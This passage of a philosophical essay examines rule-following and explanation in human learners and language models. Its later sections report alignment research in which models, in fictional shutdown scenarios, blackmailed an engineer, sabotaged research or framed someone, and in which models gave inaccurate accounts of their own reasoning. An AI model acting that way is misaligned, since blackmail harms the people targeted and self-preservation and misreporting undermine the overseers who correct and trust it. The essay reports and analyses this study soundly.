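Learners can also explain things to themselves. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people pictures of eight robots, some called glorps and the others drents. Body shape was an obvious difference that sorted six of the eight correctly, while a less obvious difference in foot shape sorted all eight. Some participants were asked to explain why each robot was a glorp or a drent, and others to describe it. The explainers were more likely to discover the foot pattern and use it to classify new robots. In further experiments, explainers also did better than people who thought aloud and people who studied the robots however they liked.

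Williams and Lombrozo suggest that explaining leads people to look for a pattern that covers every case. An explainer who notices that one round robot is a glorp and another is a drent can't settle for roundness as the explanation. In *Explanation and Prior Knowledge Interact to Guide Learning* (2013), they replaced the meaningless names with labels people could connect to what they already knew, such as "indoor" and "outdoor". People who both explained and had these labels were the most likely to find the pattern that made sense of the labels. This is some evidence that knowing what a distinction is for helps a learner pick the right one from the many that fit her examples.

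Searching for a broad pattern hinders learning when there isn't one. Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people learn categories of vehicles and of people in which a tempting pattern had exceptions. Participants who explained the examples learned these categories less well than those who didn't, because they held on to the pattern. Many ordinary rules also suggest a pattern that has exceptions. A newcomer to chess might work out for herself that a player may not castle when an opposing piece attacks any square between the king and the rook. Like Wright's wording of the rule, this neat generalisation is wrong about the queen's side.

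In the robot experiments, the learners came up with their own explanations, and nobody told them a rule's purpose. An older study is closer to the new employee's situation. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught people to operate a control panel. One group learned the procedures by rote, while the other learned how the device worked inside before having the same training. The second group learned faster, remembered more and much more often replaced an inefficient procedure with a shorter one. In a follow-up experiment, people who knew how the device worked were also better at working out procedures they hadn't been taught.

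Kieras and Bovair then tried to find out which part of the explanation had helped. People benefited from specific information about how the controls connected to the components, from which they could infer what to press. General principles and remarks about what the device was for made little difference. The same may well be true of office policies. If the new employee is told "we lost two clients because they waited a day for a reply", she can infer that she should answer chat messages, which she couldn't infer from "we value our customers".

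### Success and guidance

Someone who correctly classifies a new robot by its feet has done more than memorise the eight robots she studied. Experimenters can also change only the feet, and if her answer changes too, it depends on the feet and not on something that usually accompanies them. But no finite set of robots can exclude every other rule that fits her answers. Wittgenstein's pupil, for example, adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004.

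Her answers also cannot show that she gave them because she accepted a rule. After enough practice, she might just be disposed to call robots with one kind of feet "glorps", and she would sort them the same way as if she accepted a rule. If the experimenters ask her, she may say that glorps have pointed feet. That is good evidence that she now accepts a rule about feet, but she could have worked out the rule from her own answers after giving them.

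Failure is equally inconclusive, since a woman who accepts the rule about feet may still misjudge a robot's feet. The experiments by Kenward and colleagues are a useful comparison because they provided more evidence than success with the box. Four-year-olds left out the useless action when an adult had already performed it, which suggests that they were not just repeating a memorised sequence. But the experimenters asked five-year-olds what the actions were for, so the two findings are about different children.

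## 1982 to 2026: Whether machines follow rules, and what teaching them reasons does

A learner's answers alone never determine which rule she accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke considers and rejects the answer that a machine could settle what someone means. On this answer, Jones, whom Kripke's sceptic suspects of having meant quaddition, could build an adding machine and say that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. The machine might seem easier to interpret than a learner because an engineer can open it and see how it works.

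Kripke's objection depends on what Jones means by "the machine". If she means its program, the sceptic can interpret the program, like any other instructions, in a deviant way. If she means the physical object, it is finite and can accept numbers only up to a certain size, so its answers fit many functions besides addition. It can also break down. If a wire melts and the machine prints 5, Jones will call this a malfunction only because she already takes it to be a machine for adding. Someone who wanted a 5 there could say that it was working correctly.

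Ordinary devices raise the same question. When Tanswell and Berg (2025) wrote *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of how it stores very long numbers. The calculator failed at subtraction, but its circuits worked as designed. To decide whether to judge it by subtraction or by its design, one has to know what people wanted it for.

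A calculator follows the rule for addition in Boghossian's thin, subpersonal sense, because its programming explains its answers. If Kripke is right, this also depends on the programmers' intentions, which determine that the programmed rule is addition rather than a similar rule.

### Rules that nobody programmed

Programmers don't write a rule for addition into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes such a model as a network of simple units whose connections have numerical weights. Engineers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. They then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. If the finished model answers "125" to "68 + 57", something in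 the weights produced the answer, but no programmer chose the procedure.

Perhaps training can replace the programmer's intention. On one family of theories that Millière and Buckner discuss, an internal state represents whatever training selected it to track, and it misrepresents when something else activates it. This provides a standard of error even if no one had the rule in mind. But it does not answer Kripke. If training selected a state because it helped a model with sums of up to twenty digits, it selected that state equally for computing a function that departs from addition at twenty-one digits.

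Most participants in the debate about language models set this sceptical problem aside and ask whether a model has learned general procedures or only many particular associations. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction. A model that produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" relies on a connection between those particular words, whereas a system that applies modus ponens does the same thing whatever the premises are about.

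Some evidence suggests that models learn general procedures. In English a verb agrees with its subject, so people say "the keys to the cabinet are here", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. If a model is trained only on sentences in which the subject is next to the verb, its examples fit both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". Millière and Buckner cite work by Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained on such sentences still produced correct agreement when the subject and verb were separated. They also describe a study in which a model learned to trace chains of variables in short programs, where one variable takes its value from another. The model first used shortcuts tied to particular content, then developed a mechanism that worked whichever variables the program used. The researchers confirmed this by altering the model's internal states and observing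 how its answers changed.

Millière and Buckner report evidence that models trained on ordinary text can have a general mechanism for syllogisms that other parts of the network override when the conclusion conflicts with claims about the world in the training text. People similarly tend to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Since such mistakes don't show that a person has no rule, they don't show that a model has none either.

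A general mechanism would give a model something like Boghossian's thin kind of rule-following. The full kind requires beliefs, because even without Boghossian's Taking Condition, an inference starts from premises that someone accepts. The evidence on whether models have beliefs is unsettled. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, examined methods for finding a model's internal representation of truth. Detectors that worked on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably picked up something other than truth.

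### The space of reasons

Other philosophers look for the difference in the model's relations to other speakers. Wilfrid Sellars described knowing something as having a place in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed this idea into an account of language on which someone who asserts that a tomato is red commits herself to its being coloured, and must give a reason if others challenge her. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article that uses this account to deny that language models understand anything. Sambrotta argues that the models conform to regularities in how people talk but do not respond to norms, and that they only simulate assertion.

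A chatbot can give reasons when a user challenges it, and can withdraw a mistaken claim. Sambrotta holds that such behaviour, however sophisticated, can't establish that the system has commitments. This is plausible for some cases. If an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund, she will hold the airline to it, not the chatbot, and Sambrotta considers the view that chatbots assert things only as somebody's proxy. But if commitments consist in how people treat one another, as they roughly do for Brandom, it is unclear why people could not come to treat a machine as having some. Sambrotta would need to say what else having a commitment requires.

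Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, compare human and artificial speakers to test whether the success of chatbots supports theories on which words get their meaning from regular use. They start from Sellars's early work on language games and Paul Horwich's theory, which explains meaning without appealing to norms. One might expect the success of chatbots to support Horwich's theory especially.

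The comparison is unlikely to change anyone's mind. A model that used words and corrected itself with the same regularity as a human speaker would seem to meet Horwich's standard for implicit rule-following, but Wright could raise the same objection to that standard.

### Proofs written by AI

Tanswell and Berg apply Kripke's problem to mathematics. They assume for the sake of argument that a language model is as reliable as anyone could wish, and argue that a proof it writes still cannot give mathematicians the kind of justification that a proof normally gives. Their claim is compatible with every such proof being correct.

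They use the Miller–Rabin test, a quick check of whether a large number is prime, to separate reliability from mathematical justification. By repeating the test, a mathematician can make the chance of error as small as she likes, even smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long published proof. Yet mathematicians do not regard passing the test as a proof that the number is prime. Kenny Easwaran's explanation is that an expert must be able to become convinced by a proof just by considering its steps, whereas the test also requires her to trust that someone chose the numbers for it properly.

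According to Tanswell and Berg, trusting a model's record is like trusting the test. The model has learned from finitely many examples, so it may use a symbol differently from mathematicians in some case that nobody has checked. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. Their argument requires only that the model's outputs could stop matching addition, and they do not claim that the model would then be following a strange rule, or any rule.

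One objection is that a human colleague also learned from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that humans share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown such differences between them to be rare and easy to correct. This is close to Wittgenstein's point that following rules depends on agreement in judgements. Tanswell and Berg think people have no comparable assurance about language models, which have already behaved in strange and unpredictable ways.

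Their evidence for this last claim is becoming dated. They mention early models that could prove that the square root of 2 is irrational but often failed with the square root of 3. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt in May 2026. Tanswell and Berg's argument is meant to hold even if models are perfectly reliable, so this result does not refute it. But they also insist that they are not sceptics and that they have positive grounds for expecting models to deviate. Those grounds get weaker as models improve, so their argument depends on the technology more than they suggest.

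They agree that if experts check a model's proof as they would any other, the proof may seem to give them ordinary mathematical justification. But they doubt that experts can check a proof this way if it is at all complex. Referees know which mistakes people tend to make, but a model can make a mistake in a routine passage where no competent author would, and present it in prose that sounds authoritative. Checking also gets harder as errors get rarer, because people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens.

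A computer can check a proof if someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. Tanswell and Berg reply that if a language model does the translating, it may change the theorem or add an assumption, and the computer will approve the result. This objection is serious when a model translates a whole paper, but much less so when mathematicians have stated the theorem in Lean themselves, since they then need to check only the statement and the list of assumptions. The result would resemble the computer-assisted proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which most mathematicians accept. Mathematicians might still not understand why the theorem is true, and Tanswell and Berg are right that people want proofs to provide that understanding too.

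### Long sums and invented languages

In October 2026, the Toulouse researchers Barman, Naim and Asher used Kripke's argument to criticise the way engineers test models. Their paper, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, points out that success on any set of new examples, however unusual, is only success on another finite set. In their addition experiments, models trained on sums up to a certain number of digits were nearly perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a good deal, but none removed the collapse, and describing the rule explicitly was not enough either.

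Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned to add would get gradually worse on longer sums, as its memory came under strain. A sudden collapse suggests that these models had not learned column addition as a general procedure, but it doesn't show that they had learned something like quaddition. Other research cited in the paper found that performance on long sums depends heavily on how a model encodes each digit's position. The models may therefore have lost track of the digits, much as a person adding a long column can lose her place, which is a mistake in adding and not a switch to another rule.

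The researchers propose a test that looks for the rule more directly. They take 214 school mathematics problems and pair each with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model has to turn the first problem into a formula with variables, then apply it to the variant's numbers. Unlike an ordinary test score, this separates finding a rule from applying it, though 214 correct formulas are still only another finite set.

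*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence on the other side, against the well-known description of language models as systems that stitch together scraps of text without regard to meaning. The tasks resemble invented languages, with families of rules about double verbs and about translation. Every model showed some evidence of following every rule except the hardest one. Some evidence is a weak standard, but one would not expect models to meet it if they could only repeat familiar patterns.

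### Examples with and without explanations

Explanations can help or mislead people, depending on what they contain. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested how explanations affect language models by adding them to the worked examples in prompts. The explanations improved the answers of the largest models but not those of smaller ones.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, made a more detailed comparison with four models and six tasks. They gave the models prompts with six solved examples, some of which included a short explanation of each solution written by another model, GPT-4o-mini. They also tried giving no examples and just telling the model to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

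| Task | Examples only | Examples with explanations | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 79.1 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 67.1 | 90.0 | 80.6 |
| Judgements about causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 76.8 | 80.9 |

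Explanations made a large difference on the sarcasm and logic tasks and a small one elsewhere. Part of the benefit probably has little to do with learning from the explanations. The prompts that contained them also asked the model to write its own explanation, and on sarcasm and logic, step-by-step reasoning without any examples produced more than half of the improvement. But the explanations' content also mattered. When Dhaini and colleagues shuffled GPT-4o-mini's explanations so that they no longer matched the examples, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on average than with matching ones.

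These explanations gave application reasons, which explain why a particular sentence was sarcastic, not why anyone would want to detect sarcasm. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) also used application reasons in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained a small model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness, using either the ratings alone or ratings with explanations such as "repetitive phrasing". Explanations improved the results in all 18 comparisons.

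Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words taken from them. On one set of conversations, the average squared error in judging naturalness was 0.0184 after training on ratings alone, 0.0126 with real explanations and 0.0170 with the jumbled words. The jumbled words therefore gave about a quarter of the benefit of real explanations. Random words from a dictionary helped much less consistently. The researchers suggest that extra text keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely, much as noise does when training image-recognition systems. Anyone who finds that explanations improve a model should therefore check whether meaningless text would produce some of the same improvement.

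In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that models can generalise more flexibly from information in their prompt than from the same information in their training data. For example, a model trained on "Ann is Ben's mother" may be unable to say who Ann's son is, though it could easily answer with that sentence in its prompt. The researchers improved the trained models by having a model draw such inferences from text in its prompt, then adding them to the training data. In effect, they spelled out some applications of the sentence in advance, which a person who understood it would not need.

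### Reasons and firm rules in Claude's constitution

Developers of AI systems also have to decide whether to teach their models the reasons for a rule. In late 2024 OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which trains a model on the text of its safety rules and on examples of reasoning that applies them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document it uses in training that describes how they should behave. It replaced a list of separate principles, and most of it explains why Claude should behave that way.

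Anthropic gives two main reasons for this. Nobody can foresee every situation, so a model that follows a rule rigidly will sometimes defeat the rule's purpose. Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader. Suppose it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this wouldn't help the user. Claude might learn to protect itself at the user's expense, and do so in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. This is another version of the problem about finite examples, since the same replies fit both a rule about referrals and a policy of avoiding blame.

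For a few especially dangerous matters, such as helping people make biological weapons, the constitution keeps firm rules. Anthropic accepts that a firm rule may give the wrong result in rare cases. Firm rules let people predict what a model will do and see when it has broken a rule, and a user can't argue the model out of them. Schauer defended entrenched rules for human officials on similar grounds. If a model went only by a rule's rationale, someone who wanted help with a weapon could invent a story in which helping would serve the rule's purpose. Anthropic also explains its firm rules, so a model can learn what a rule is for without being free to set it aside whenever the purpose seems to require it.

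Anthropic gives human oversight special priority for a related reason. It thinks its training is imperfect and that a current model may have mistaken views or bad values without anyone knowing. Such a model would be a poor judge of when the reasons for oversight apply.

### Demonstrations and reasons in Claude's training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model reasons works better than giving it demonstrations. Their work grew out of fictional scenarios in which a model works on its own with access to a company's email. In one, the model can discover that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

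They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. For a second set, they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. These responses contained much more discussion of why the assistant should not do what the scenario tempted it to do. A third set consisted of ordinary conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

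| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. This counts against the idea that the model had only learned how to behave in stories about blackmail, since the advice conversations never put the assistant in that situation. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone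 but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, links these findings to what the company had hypothesised when discussing the constitution. The experiment does show that demonstrations can be a poor way to teach. Every transcript in the first set showed an assistant resisting temptation, yet the rate of bad behaviour fell by only a third. It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the extra instructions also introduced new content, such as respect for rules and human decisions. The quality of the writing also mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each response in the advice conversations to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, even though the assistant was still giving advice. A version with the reasons scrambled,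 like the one Shah and colleagues used, would help show how much of the effect depends on what the reasons mean.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, with narration describing the characters' decisions. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation.

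### Having a reason and acting for it

If a model trained on reasons behaves well in a situation unlike any in its training, it has extended the rule correctly, as its developers wanted. The claim that it represents the rule's rationale is stronger, and the claim that it acted for that reason is stronger still. The experiments on Claude mainly support the claim that the model extends the rule correctly, and each of the two stronger claims needs its own evidence.

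Millière and Buckner explain that to find a representation, researchers must show that an internal state carries information about something and that the model uses that information. Their best-known example is a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal states. When they altered a state to change the encoded colour of a piece, the model's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. However, later work suggests that the model relied on a large collection of local shortcuts rather than one consistent picture of the game.

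A similar experiment on Claude would involve looking for a state that registers, say, whether an action would deceive Claude's overseers, and testing whether altering that state changed what Claude did. Kutasov and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They found that models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so the models had probably done more than memorise it. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

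A model's ability to state a rule is weak evidence that it follows the rule. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it in a way that no person who understood the definition would. They tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often failed to classify examples correctly or to produce their own. One correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, and then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a correct definition would still not show that the model used the definition to reach its answer.

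In the same year, Anthropic found another kind of mismatch, in a case where the answer was right. Its researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum while others worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. That method would justify the answer but did not produce it. On the ACRE model, a rule that someone follows must explain what she does, so Anthropic's model was not following the rule it described.

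Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning has a similar weakness. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps may have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to what it does. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to pick out the words behind their verdict on a text also got better at other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting the text to change the verdict. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned to explain its answers to one set of questions and, separately, learned a new way of answering nonsense questions. Without being trained to explain the new behaviour, it did so correctly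 for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of those it had not. A version of the model without the new training explained the behaviour no better than chance.

So a model's description of its own behavior can stay accurate as that behavior changes. But describing behavior accurately is different from acting for a reason. An office worker might notice that she always answers customers before colleagues. She can then describe the habit accurately and predict what she will do tomorrow, though she never adopted it as a policy.

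*Self-CTRL* (2026) tries the opposite approach and trains a model to follow the rules it states. The model may then follow its rules on training prompts but break them on new ones. If a rule is vague, the model can also satisfy it just by becoming better behaved in general, and an observer who had never seen the rule could then predict its behaviour nearly as well as one who had.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?" The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a person, it would suggest that she knew the rules but had not fully accepted them. Applying that description to a model assumes that the model has a point of view from which it could accept a rule. Boghossian denied that a calculator has one, and experiments on behaviour have not established that language models do.
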